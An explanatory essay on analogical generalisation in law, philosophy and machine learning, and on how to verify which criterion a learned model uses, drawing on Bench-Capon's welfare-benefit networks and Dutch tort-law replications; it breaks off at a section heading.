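# Analogical generalisation by learned models and how it can be verified

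## The problem of learning from cases without a stated rule

Analogical generalisation means applying the decision from already decided cases to a new case that resembles them in the respects that matter, as courts do with precedents. Models that learn from examples also generalise from old cases to new ones, but it is far from obvious that they do it in the same way, or how to find out.

A new official at a benefits office gets a folder of old claims. Each file describes a claimant and is stamped "granted" or "refused", with no explanation. Each file is a case, meaning a described situation together with the decision given to it. The official must use these decided files (the source cases) to decide a new claim (the target case). The past decisions depended on a feature or combination of features, called the criterion, which may never have been written down.

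A model can be trained on the folder of stamped claims. The model is a long calculation that turns a description of a claim into an output, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs the calculation on each file, compares the output with the stamp, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights are all that the model keeps of the folder, and no rule such as "grant if the claimant is over 65" is written in them.

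Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, can learn from the files in two other ways. Engineers can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on the files after its general training, and this changes its weights. Or they can put the files in the model's context, the text it receives along with the question. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the files affect only the answers given while they are in the context.

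### Why the examples leave the criterion open

Suppose each file records only three yes/no features, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. If a rule is any list that assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight, there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each label for a new case halves the number of rules that fit the examples. After four distinct cases, 16 rules still fit all the examples. For any case the learner has not yet seen, 8 of them give "yes" and 8 give "no".

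Adding more examples does not solve this problem. If seven of eight possible cases are labelled, two rules still fit them, and those rules disagree about the eighth. Vidal concludes more generally, in the lecture slide *Unbiased Learner*, that a learner that admits every possible rule cannot generalise beyond its examples and would have to see every case.

The teaching slides *Classification (Categorization)* illustrate the problem with objects that are small or large, red or blue, and circles or triangles. A small red circle and a large red circle get the label "positive"; a small red triangle and a large blue circle get "negative". Here are four rules that fit all four examples, with the labels they give the four remaining objects.

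| Rule | Small blue circle | Large red triangle | Small blue triangle | Large blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and a circle | no | no | no | no |
| A small circle, or large and red | yes | yes | no | no |
| Neither a red triangle nor a blue circle | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anything except the two negative examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The slides also list plain memorisation, which accepts only the two positive objects. If there are only two sizes, this gives the same results as "red and a circle". If a medium red circle is added, "red and a circle" accepts it but memorisation rejects it.

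A learner can generalise from examples only if it prefers some rules to others before it sees them. Such a preference is called a bias, and the textbook section *Limitations* describes the most common one, which is to pick the simplest rule that fits. But which rule is simplest depends on how someone recorded the cases. The rule "exactly one of x and y holds" takes two features to state if the records list only x and y, but one if they also include the feature "x and y differ". So a model that generalises well from a few examples must have got a preference from its design or earlier training, and usually nobody wrote that preference down either.

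### Which likenesses count

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, retells an example of this problem from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat when he enters church and expects his son to do the same. The boy cannot tell from the act alone which features of it to copy. For example, he cannot tell whether it matters which hand his father used or how slowly he took off the hat.

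Counting resemblances will not help him. The law professor Cass Sunstein wrote, in an article that Caputo quotes, that "Everything is similar in infinite ways to everything else", and different in just as many. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* examines a formal counterpart, Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", by which any two different things satisfy the same number of predicates in common as any other two. If each of the 256 rules for the eight coloured shapes is a predicate, exactly 64 are true of both the small red circle and the large red circle, and exactly 64 are true of both the small red circle and the large blue triangle. If resemblance depended on the number of shared predicates, any two objects would be equally alike, which Blumson calls absurd. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that only some predicates pick out real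 properties, but this requires a way to decide which predicates those are.

Psychologists reached much the same conclusion from experiments. *Respects for Similarity* quotes Murphy and Medin's observation that the weight of a feature changes with the context and the task, so that "how similar are these two things?" has no unique answer.

In law, the choice of which similarities count can decide who wins. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) imagines that an airline has fired a copilot for refusing to fly a plane the copilot thought unsafe. Employers in the copilot's state may generally dismiss people for any reason. The courts have made exceptions for employees who refused to commit a crime, claimed workers' compensation or cooperated with the police. They have refused exceptions for smoking on the premises, for reporting a bank's possible regulatory violations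 to a credit bureau, and for outside political activity. The court must decide which of these cases the copilot's case is like.

One principle would forbid firing anyone for an objectively reasonable judgement that some action is necessary to save lives. Another would always permit firing someone who refuses a superior's reasonable, job-related order that does not require committing a crime. Both principles are consistent with the earlier decisions, but they give opposite answers in the copilot's case. Sunstein concludes that a court needs a principle before it can judge which precedent is closer, and that choosing the principle requires an evaluative judgement. For that reason, he argued in 2001 that computer programs could not yet reason by analogy, though he left open that later ones might. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) divided the process into five steps and still considered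 the difficult step to be finding the principle that explains the outcome of the source case.

He concedes that precedents sometimes allow only one plausible outcome in a new case. If an employer may not fire someone for helping the authorities investigate its apparent drug use, no plausible principle lets it fire someone for helping them investigate its apparent tax fraud.

### How lawyers follow and distinguish

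A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court must treat as settling the law for cases that are the same in the relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives trust property to someone who knows nothing of the wrong and pays nothing. The court orders the recipient to return the property, and its ruling rests on three facts: it was trust property, it was transferred in breach of trust, and the recipient did not pay for it.

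In a later case all three facts recur, but this recipient has also relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan. The later court may follow the precedent or distinguish it by holding that this kind of reliance entitles the recipient to keep the property. A distinction is a difference between two cases that gives a reason not to apply the first decision to the second. If the court distinguishes the precedent, its narrower ruling must keep the three original conditions and still produce the original result on the original facts.

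Even so, a single decision does not show how broadly it applies. In a famous case, a manufacturer had to compensate a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing capable of causing injury if negligently made. A badly made razor that hurts someone fits only the last two descriptions. Lawyers usually choose the right level of generality by reading the court's reasons. They also use a trained ability to recognise relevant similarities, which *Analogy Expertise and Experience* traces to legal knowledge and practice. The official's folder contains only stamps, and most training data of this kind also records decisions without reasons.

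### Three ways from old cases to a new one

Consider a hospital with one free parking space, which a manager awards each month without explanation. In the third month the decision is open.

| Month | Applicant | Job | Vehicle | Building | Shift | Lives away | Got the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | nurse | van | north | night | 12 km | yes |
| 1 | Ben | nurse | car | south | day | 5 km | no |
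| 1 | Carl | clerk | car | north | day | 3 km | no |
| 2 | Dora | nurse | van | north | night | 30 km | yes |
| 2 | Emil | clerk | van | south | day | 20 km | no |
| 2 | Fay | clerk | car | south | day | 10 km | no |
| 3 | Gus | nurse | van | north | day | 8 km | ? |
| 3 | Hana | clerk | car | south | night | 6 km | ? |
| 3 | Ivo | clerk | car | south | day | 15 km | ? |

Exemplar-based generalisation decides a new case by its overall similarity to stored or displayed examples. If we ignore distance, Gus matches both past winners on job, vehicle and building, three of the four features. Hana and Ivo look most like Fay, who lost, so this method gives Gus the space.

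Rule-based generalisation means finding the few features that are enough to explain the examples. Working nights is the only feature that by itself separates every winner from every loser, so under this approach the space goes to Hana.

Relational analogy matches the relations within two situations, whether or not the things related are alike. Each winner lived farther away than anyone else who applied that month. No fixed cut-off would capture this, since Ana won at 12 km and Emil lost at 20 km. In the third month, Ivo lives farthest away.

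Researchers have long used laboratory category tasks to study the boundary between learning rules and remembering examples. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a task devised by Shepard and colleagues in which people sort eight figures that vary in shape, size and type of interior line. In the easiest of the six category structures, a single feature determines the category. Three others combine a one-feature rule with exceptions, and in the last people have to memorise every item. A learner might well use rules for some cases and stored examples for others, even within one task.

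The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory is the standard account of relational analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) separates attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which link two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Drawing an analogy means pairing up the objects, discarding their attributes and trying to keep their relations. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is therefore no better than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

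People carry over only some relations when they draw an analogy. When they compare the atom with the solar system, they carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" but not "the sun is hotter than the planet". Gentner explains this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to an interconnected system. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and motion, so if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would have to revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. By the same reasoning, "lives farther away than" is a promising relation in the parking example if it is connected to other relations, such as a longer journey making a car more necessary.

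Gentner treats analogy and the application of a general law as ends of a continuum. Once someone says "give the space to whoever lives farthest", the relational analogy has become a rule about relations. People also have trouble finding relational matches. In an experiment by Trench and Minervino, reported in Gentner (2025), *Analogy*, participants had to argue by analogy about situations that paralleled the plots of films they had seen. Seventy percent drew on the film when the new situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when the surface resemblance was low.

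### What it could mean to verify a model's generalisation

Someone verifying a model might want to know whether its decisions are right, whether it used the right criterion to make them, or whether the inference from old cases to new ones was justified. Evidence for one of these can be nearly useless for establishing the others.

Testing the decisions is the easy part, since it only requires holding back some cases with known answers and counting the errors. But if every test month includes an applicant who is a night nurse from the north building, drives a van and lives farthest away, all three methods would choose that applicant every time, and a perfect score would not show which method was used.

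To identify the criterion, an investigator needs cases like the third month, where the candidate criteria lead to different choices. Such cases distinguish only the criteria that the investigator thought to compare. For example, choosing Gus suggests overall similarity, but the two-feature rule "a nurse with a van" also fits all six past decisions and picks Gus.

Another option is to ask the model what rule it has learned. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task in which people had learned the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from labelled objects. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and the hidden rules ranged from "blue" to "blue or small, but not both" to comparisons with other objects in the set. After each batch of labels, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to state the rule and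 then label a new batch. On the 34 rules that only combined features, it labelled about 93 percent of the later objects correctly, the same as people, but its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44 percent of cases.

Loo and colleagues checked whether the model followed its stated rules, and found that 96 percent of its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated. Some of these rules were wrong but good approximations. When the true rule was "circle implies blue", the model stated "rectangle or triangle", which accounted for 93 percent of the labels it had seen. On the 78 harder rules, which involved comparisons between objects, the model's final stated rule was never equivalent to the true one.

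Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read specific information from the activations, such as which applicant lives farthest away. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal intervention. They change the activation so that it encodes Hana instead of Ivo as the farthest applicant, and check whether the model's choice switches to Hana.

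If it does, the investigator has good evidence that distance drove the decision, but no evidence that it should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that gives its conclusion only some degree of support. Here, the degree of support depends on whether a longer commute makes a parking space more necessary. That is a question about the hospital and its staff, so nobody can answer it by examining the model.

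## When an inference from one case to another is justified

Philosophers and logicians have tried to work out what must be true of two cases for a decision about one to support the same decision about the other. Their answers apply equally to judges, scientists and learned models, because they are about the cases, not who or what compares them.

### The bare argument from analogy

Let S be the source case, T the target case, P the features they share, and Q a further feature of S. The simplest argument from analogy has the following form.

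1. S has P, and S has Q.
2. T has P.
3. Therefore, T has Q.

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, compare two arguments by analogy about a pair of 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks. One car is worth about $3,500, which is a good reason to think the other is worth about the same. If one is red, that is hardly a reason to think the other is red. Both arguments have the same form and true premises, so the difference in strength must come from something the premises leave out.

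Similarity between two cases, however well measured, is not enough to justify an inference from one to the other. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, imagines someone who has examined a single red robin and found that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. The next red robin will probably have the same proportions but not the scratch, yet the similarity between the two birds is the same for both inferences. Exemplar-based generalisation can avoid this problem by weighting features differently for each question, but then the weights have to contain the information about what matters to that question.

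The number of similarities between two cases may not be a reliable measure of how strong the argument is. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this ratio depends on how someone lists the properties, and that people who want to persuade others tend to list the ones that support their conclusion. Some similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives the example that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

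In a 1936 textbook, the logician George Joyce added the condition that the shared feature must be causally connected with the inferred one. Norton replies in *The Material Theory of Induction* that many failed analogies meet this condition. For example, whales live underwater like fish, and living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales have no gills.

### Hesse's requirements

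The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. She wrote an analogy as two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, and vertical relations connect properties within a column, such as having liquid water and supporting life in the column for Earth.

Hesse required some observable similarity between source and target. She also required a causal relation, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. Finally, the target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction using an analogy to fluid flow. Once they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed Hesse's last requirement, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

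All three requirements exclude some good arguments. Analogies are common in mathematics, where observable similarity plays no role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which no causal link was known. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too, without knowing of any causal link between this attraction and the twelve shared properties. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. A box has one more dimension than a rectangle, which matters for some inferences from rectangles to boxes but not for others.

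### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha's articulation model (2010) keeps Hesse's columns but begins with the connection inside the source. The model requires a "prior association", an explicit connection between P and Q in the source case, which can be a cause, a proof, an explanation, a function or a statistical correlation. It also requires a "potential for generalisation", meaning that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target.

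To apply these principles, one first identifies the critical factors, which are the features of the source that play an essential part in the connection. Bartha (2020) gives two tests in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. At least one critical factor must have a counterpart known to be present in the target, and no critical factor may have a counterpart known to be absent. Other differences may weaken the analogy but do not block it.

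Bartha illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. The analogous conjecture is that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length. The first step is to write out the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, the fixed perimeter means that x + y = c for some constant c, so the area is x(c − x). This is largest where its derivative, c − 2x, equals zero, which gives x = y = c/2. The critical factors are the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and the theorem used to find a maximum from a derivative. Each has a counterpart for boxes, so the conjecture passes. It is also true, because with x + y + z = c, the volume xy(c − x − y) is largest when every edge is c/3.

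Scientists often learn which factors are critical only after drawing an analogy. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran traces the argument that Mars may have life because, like Earth, it orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has at least one moon. Life on Earth needs an atmosphere and liquid water, so the discovery that Mars lacked them greatly weakened the analogy. The analogy recovered somewhat when scientists found that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold on Mars looked like a critical difference until biologists found life in Antarctic ice and rocks. Scientists could not have identified the critical factors by following Gentner's preference for connected systems of relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Antarctica's frozen lakes match present-day Mars more systematically than they match the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years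 ago, even though the warmer Mars was probably the better place for life.

An argument that passes Bartha's tests shows only that its conclusion is worth investigating. Bartha defends this inference with the example of shopping for a used car. If a buyer is still considering one car, and a second car shares some of the features the buyer cares about, it would be unreasonable to rule out the second car when the buyer knows of no relevant difference between them. The buyer would still need to know much more before deciding to buy it.

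As Easwaran notes, the requirements are weak, since one shared critical factor is enough if there is no known critical difference. The less we know about the target, the more easily an argument meets them. That is harmless for a scientist choosing what to test next, but a benefits office deciding a claim needs stronger support.

Another difficulty arises in the trust case, where the later recipient of trust property meets all three conditions of the original ruling but has also relied on the gift. Under Bartha's two tests, this reliance blocks the inference only if its absence was a critical factor in the first case, and the original ruling does not settle whether it was.

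### Norton's local facts and Bartha's reply

John Norton thinks that adding conditions to the bare argument will never produce a satisfactory rule, because each new condition contains a term that needs its own account. Hesse, for instance, lists several theories of causation, and a given relation can count as causal under one but not another. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* makes a similar complaint about the words "essential", "causal", "relevant" and "critical".

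Norton proposes that each good analogy rests on its own "fact of analogy", a local fact that covers both source and target. One example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope he saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and eventually joined the edge, just as the rising sun on Earth lights the peaks before the plains. Norton argues that the inference depended on the fact that the moving dark patches were shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight, and that the similarity to Earth was mostly a convenient way of putting it. From that fact, Galileo could use geometry to infer that the moon had mountains and that the tallest was about four miles high. The risk was that something other than shadows might have produced the patches.

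If this is right, we should test an analogy by checking the fact it depends on. For example, the Reynolds analogy lets engineers use the friction on a fluid in a pipe to estimate how fast the fluid loses heat. The inference depends on the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Engineers tested the equation by measuring both sides, rather than by weighing up the similarities between heat and momentum. They found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid in smooth flow.

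Bartha agrees that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, and says he never offered one. He objects that investigators are often still looking for the fact of analogy when they draw the inference. For example, people can reasonably guess the result about boxes before they have a theorem covering every number of dimensions, which would make that result a special case. Similarly, some nineteenth-century physicists suggested that the light from hydrogen might behave like the sound of a tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between its frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so on Norton's account their inference had no warrant. Bartha thinks the idea was worth testing, even though it eventually failed the tests.

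Which side of this dispute is right depends largely on what the conclusion is for. Bartha's account is persuasive for choosing which ideas to investigate. When somebody has to act on the conclusion, Norton's demand for a supporting fact seems right, although it doesn't explain how we know that fact. In the epilogue of *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton accepts that this may lead to something like a regress, because we learn the supporting facts through further inductive inferences that need supporting facts of their own.

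### The determination rule

Davies and Russell looked for one kind of background knowledge that would make an analogical inference logically valid. Their answer was the determination rule. P determines Q when any two cases that are alike in P are also alike in Q:

For all x and y, if P(x) = P(y), then Q(x) = Q(y).

P may stand for a single feature or for several together. In Davies's example, Bob and Sue own cars of the same kind. Sue tells Bob that a dealer has offered her $3,500 for hers as a trade-in. Bob can reason as follows.

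1. If two cars have the same make, model, design, engine, condition and year, they have the same trade-in value.
2. Both cars are Ford Mustangs from 1982, with the GLX design, a V6 engine and good condition.
3. Sue's car has a trade-in value of $3,500.
4. Therefore, Bob's car has a trade-in value of $3,500.

If Bob's car is worth only $2,000, one of the first three statements must be false. The corresponding argument about red paint fails because its first premise is false, since cars that match on all six features can still differ in colour.

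When Q is a yes-or-no matter, the rule can be even simpler: either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has Q. Davies suggests that we might assume this about tolls for cars leaving San Francisco on the Golden Gate Bridge. If we then saw one driver pay, we could infer that they all have to.

A determination rule can also select a different source case than overall similarity would. Davies and Russell describe a program that must infer Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is an Italian man of the same height who speaks Italian, and Jill is a slightly shorter British woman who speaks English. Giuseppe matches Jack on more features. But the program has the rule that nationality determines native language, with an exception for the Swiss, so it uses Jill, who shares Jack's nationality, and infers that Jack speaks English.

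### Whether the source case still adds anything

An old difficulty with turning analogies into deductions is that the known case can become unnecessary. In Aristotle's example, someone argues that Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes because the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil. The argument relies on the general claim that war against neighbours is an evil. Anyone who already accepts that claim can apply it directly to Athens and Thebes, without considering the Phocians. If Bob already knows what determines a car's value, does he still need to know about Sue's car?

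Sue's car is not redundant, because Bob can know what the value depends on without knowing how it depends on it. Before he spoke to Sue, he had the first premise and a full description of his own car, but these were compatible with any price, and only Sue's car supplied the figure. Davies and Russell required of any solution that the background knowledge not imply the conclusion without the source case. They called this the non-redundancy problem. Much everyday knowledge meets this requirement. For example, we may know that a student athlete's coach depends on school, year, sport and sex without being able to name any coach.

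So the reply succeeds, but the argument is only as reliable as its determination rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that people usually have such a rule. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, meperidine, and saw their tails curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed correctly that meperidine might also relieve pain. Nobody knew all the factors that pain relief depends on, so he had no determination rule. Establishing one would have been at least as hard as justifying his guess.

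Past decisions may also fit several determination rules at once. In the parking example, shift alone determines all six past outcomes, and so do job and vehicle together, but the two rules give the third month's space to different people. Both arguments are valid, but the six decisions cannot show which rule is true.

Adding features to a determination rule makes it more likely to be true, and cannot make a true rule false. If shift determines the outcome, then shift, job and vehicle together also determine it. But extra features make matching source cases harder to find. Davies and Russell list "case description determines legal outcome" as a determination rule. If the description is complete enough, no two cases will match, and the rule can't be used to infer the outcome of a new case.

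Many useful rules have exceptions, and for these Davies defines a statistical version called uniformity. It is based on the probability, for each value of P, that two cases with that value have the same value of Q. If all observed values of P are weighted equally, the uniformity is the average of these probabilities.

Suppose someone has seen ten species of bird. In nine of them, birds of the same species always have the same colour, while in the tenth, two birds match only one time in ten. Averaged over species, the uniformity of colour given species is (9 × 1 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.91. If we averaged over pairs of birds instead, and 90 percent of the same-species pairs came from the tenth species, the result would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Davies recommends averaging over species when the next bird belongs to a species not seen before. The same choice arises when estimating uniformity from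 a benefits archive in which most claims are of one type.

### What a checker would have to establish

Suppose a model trained on the benefits office's folder grants a new claim. By Davies and Russell's standard, a checker first has to find the features on which the model's answer depends. If the suspected features are age and income, the checker can keep those fixed, change everything else in the file, and see whether the answer stays the same. The checker then has to show that age and income actually determine whether someone is entitled to the benefit. The model doesn't have to contain a statement of the rule. Davies states that an inference is sound to the extent that the determination holds, whatever technique produced the inference.

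Showing that the model gives identical files identical answers would not be enough. Another of Davies and Russell's examples, "Program input determines program output", is true of any deterministic model, including one whose decisions are all wrong.

Non-redundancy suggests a separate test of whether the old cases contributed to the answer. If the files are in a language model's context, the checker can reverse the stamps on the matching cases and see whether the answer reverses too. If it does not, the model may be using something it learned earlier, such as general information about benefits law. Its answer could still be correct, but the cases in the context would not be the reason for it. If the model learned the cases in training, the checker would need to train a second model on the reversed stamps.

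Hesse's causal condition requires evidence about how the office decides claims. If every claimant over 65 in the folder also applied on paper, the checker would have to find out whether age or the paper form led officials to grant those claims, for instance by asking them to decide a claim from a 70-year-old who applied online.

To apply Bartha's model, the checker needs a list of the critical factors and pairs of files that differ in one respect. The learned model should stop extending an old decision when a critical factor is missing, and keep extending it when only an unimportant detail changes. Even if it does both, Bartha's tests only support taking the resulting decision seriously.

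On Norton's view, the checker would have to start again in each new field, as engineers did when they tested the Reynolds analogy separately for gases and liquids. Good results on benefit claims would not justify relying on the same model for injury claims until someone had investigated what decisions on those claims depend on.

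## Neural networks trained on benefit and tort claims

Checking whether a model has learned the right criterion is much easier if the checker wrote the criterion. For *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit, wrote a program that generated claims and decided them by the benefit's rules, and trained neural networks on the decided claims without giving them the rules. "Open texture" is the vagueness of legal concepts whose limits no one has fixed in advance. Supporters of neural networks hoped that a network could learn such concepts from past cases, which would save experts the work of analysing them. In a later commentary, Verheij describes the paper's question as whether a learner can recover the rationale behind decisions from the cases alone.

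Bench-Capon chose an invented benefit because nobody can judge the criterion a network learns in a poorly understood field. The invented conditions have sharp boundaries, but similar experiments with blurred boundaries gave broadly the same results.

### The benefit and its six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions.

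1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

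Twelve features determine whether a claim meets these conditions, five of them for the contribution record. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, which have no effect on the decision, so each case had 64 features. The first and last conditions are awkward because they combine features. In the first, the claimant's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. In the last, living far from the hospital counts against a claimant whose spouse is an in-patient but in favour of one whose spouse is an out-patient.

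The program generated 2,400 training cases, half granted and half refused. For each of the six conditions, it made 200 refused claims that failed that condition and filled in the other features at random. Most refused claims therefore failed several conditions, about four on average. Later papers call this type A data. In type B data, each refused claim fails exactly one condition.

Each network passed the 64 numbers through one, two or three hidden layers of simple units to a single output, where 1 meant granting the claim and 0 meant refusing it. The three networks correctly decided 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent of 2,000 new type A claims. Bench-Capon thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

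### Two missing conditions

To find out what the networks had learned about pensionable age, Bench-Capon built what later papers call a dedicated test set. Every case satisfied all the other conditions, so only the age condition could decide the outcome. The ages ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. A network that had learned the right criterion would output 0 below pensionable age and 1 at or above it.

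The networks with one and two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 even at very low ages, so they would have granted the benefit to a child who met the other conditions. The three-layer network did respond to age and sex, but it granted claims at far too young an age and separated the qualifying ages for men and women by 15 years instead of 5. It also had the lowest accuracy of the three. When Bench-Capon varied the distance and the type of patient, all three networks gave outputs close to 1 throughout. In legal terms, the networks extended the decision to grant the benefit to cases they should have distinguished.

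The networks could score so well because a type A claim that fails one condition usually fails others too. Suppose a network has learned four conditions perfectly and treats the other two as always satisfied. In a set of 2,400 claims, 1,200 should be refused. The network correctly refuses the 800 that were generated to fail one of the four conditions it has learned. The program generated the other 400 to fail one of the two missing conditions, but filled in the rest of their features at random. If each learned condition fails half the time, the first rules out 200 of these 400 claims, the second 100 more, the third 50 and the fourth 25, so the network wrongly grants only 25. It also grants every valid claim, so it decides 2,375 of the 2,400 correctly, or about 98.96 percent.

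Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added larger training sets. They also calculated accuracy for the dedicated tests, for which Bench-Capon had only drawn graphs. The table gives average percentages over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer; deeper networks scored similarly.

| Training cases | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
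|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 type A | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 2,400 type B | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 type B | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

After training on 2,400 type A cases, the network did no better than chance on the two dedicated tests. Half the claims in the patient-distance test are valid, so granting all of them would also score 50 percent. In the age-gender test, 57.5 percent of the claims are invalid, so refusing every claim would have scored higher than the network.

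The type B score suggests that the network had not fully learned the other four conditions either. If it had ignored two conditions completely and applied the other four correctly, it would have got 400 of the 2,400 type B cases wrong and scored 83.3 percent, but it scored only 72 percent. Wrongly refused valid claims can explain only about one percentage point of the difference, because the type A test contains the same kind of valid claims and the network made very few mistakes there. So it must also have granted many claims that failed just one of the other four conditions.

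With about twenty times as much type A data, accuracy on similar cases rose to 99.8 percent, but the dedicated scores reached only 60 and 64 percent, because age or distance makes a difference in very few type A cases. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a random claim meets the contribution condition with probability 6/32, the spouse and absence conditions with probability 1/2 each, and the capital condition with probability about 3/10. The probability that it meets all four is the product of these, about 1.4 percent. Only a third of the refusals target age or distance, so the other four conditions can explain all but about 6 refusals in a set of 2,400 cases, and all but about 120 in a set of 50,000. The four-condition rule therefore fits nearly all the training cases as well as the true one, just as several rules fitted the coloured shapes.

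The networks could learn both the age-gender and patient-distance conditions. Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only these two conditions and no noise features. After training on 50,000 type A cases, networks with two or three hidden layers scored above 98 percent on both dedicated tests.

### Repairing the criterion by changing the cases

Bench-Capon retrained the networks on type B cases. On type B test cases, the one-layer network's accuracy rose from 72.25 to 97.91 percent and the two-layer network's from 76.67 to 98.08 percent. The three-layer network never got much above 80 percent. The age graph now showed the correct five-year gap between women and men, but the networks still granted claims 15 years too early, from age 45 for women and 50 for men. The networks switched between near and far at about 40 miles instead of 50.

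The one-layer network's ordinary accuracy score, measured on type A test cases, was 99.25 percent both before and after retraining, even though its criterion had changed a great deal.

In the 2021 replication, type B training with 2,400 cases raised both dedicated scores by more than 30 percentage points. With 50,000 cases, the networks switched from refusing to granting at the correct ages of 60 and 65.

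It therefore matters which type of data a real archive resembles. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so refused claims would tend to fail only one or two conditions, and by small margins. That would make an archive more like type B. As Bench-Capon pointed out, this assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, consider type A more realistic because its designer controls so little of the distribution. Neither paper settles the matter with figures from a real archive. An office that didn't know its own conditions could not find out which type its archive resembles by sorting its refusals, because it would have to know which conditions each claim failed.

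### The same fault in Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues then used a real body of law, the two articles of the Dutch civil code that set out when someone must repair the damage caused by a wrongful act. There must be damage, and an unlawful act must have caused it. The act must be imputable to the person through fault, by law or by common opinion. If the act breached a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty must include preventing such damage.

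The law can be written as a logical rule over ten yes/no features, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Of these, 112 lead to a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 examples decided practically all cases correctly, but a checker with examples of every possible case could look up the answer. The networks trained on 500 examples are more interesting because those examples covered only about 35 percent of the possible cases. They still decided 98 to 99 percent of ordinary test cases correctly.

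The dedicated test for imputability has 128 cases, and in 16 of them the act is not imputable to the person. The three-layer network should have output 0 on those 16, but its average output was 0.875. Steging and colleagues conclude that it wrongly found imputability in 87.5 percent of them. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the network's overall accuracy on this test was 91.45 percent, or about 11 errors in 128 cases. Even if all the errors fell among the 16, the share would be 68 percent. By either figure, the network got most of the 16 wrong. Its overall accuracy is only about four percentage points above the 87.5 percent it would score by finding a duty to repair in every case.

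The training data again explains much of this. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Half of the 500 training examples were cases without that duty, so on average imputability alone would have decided only about four of those 250.

### A method for evaluating the criterion

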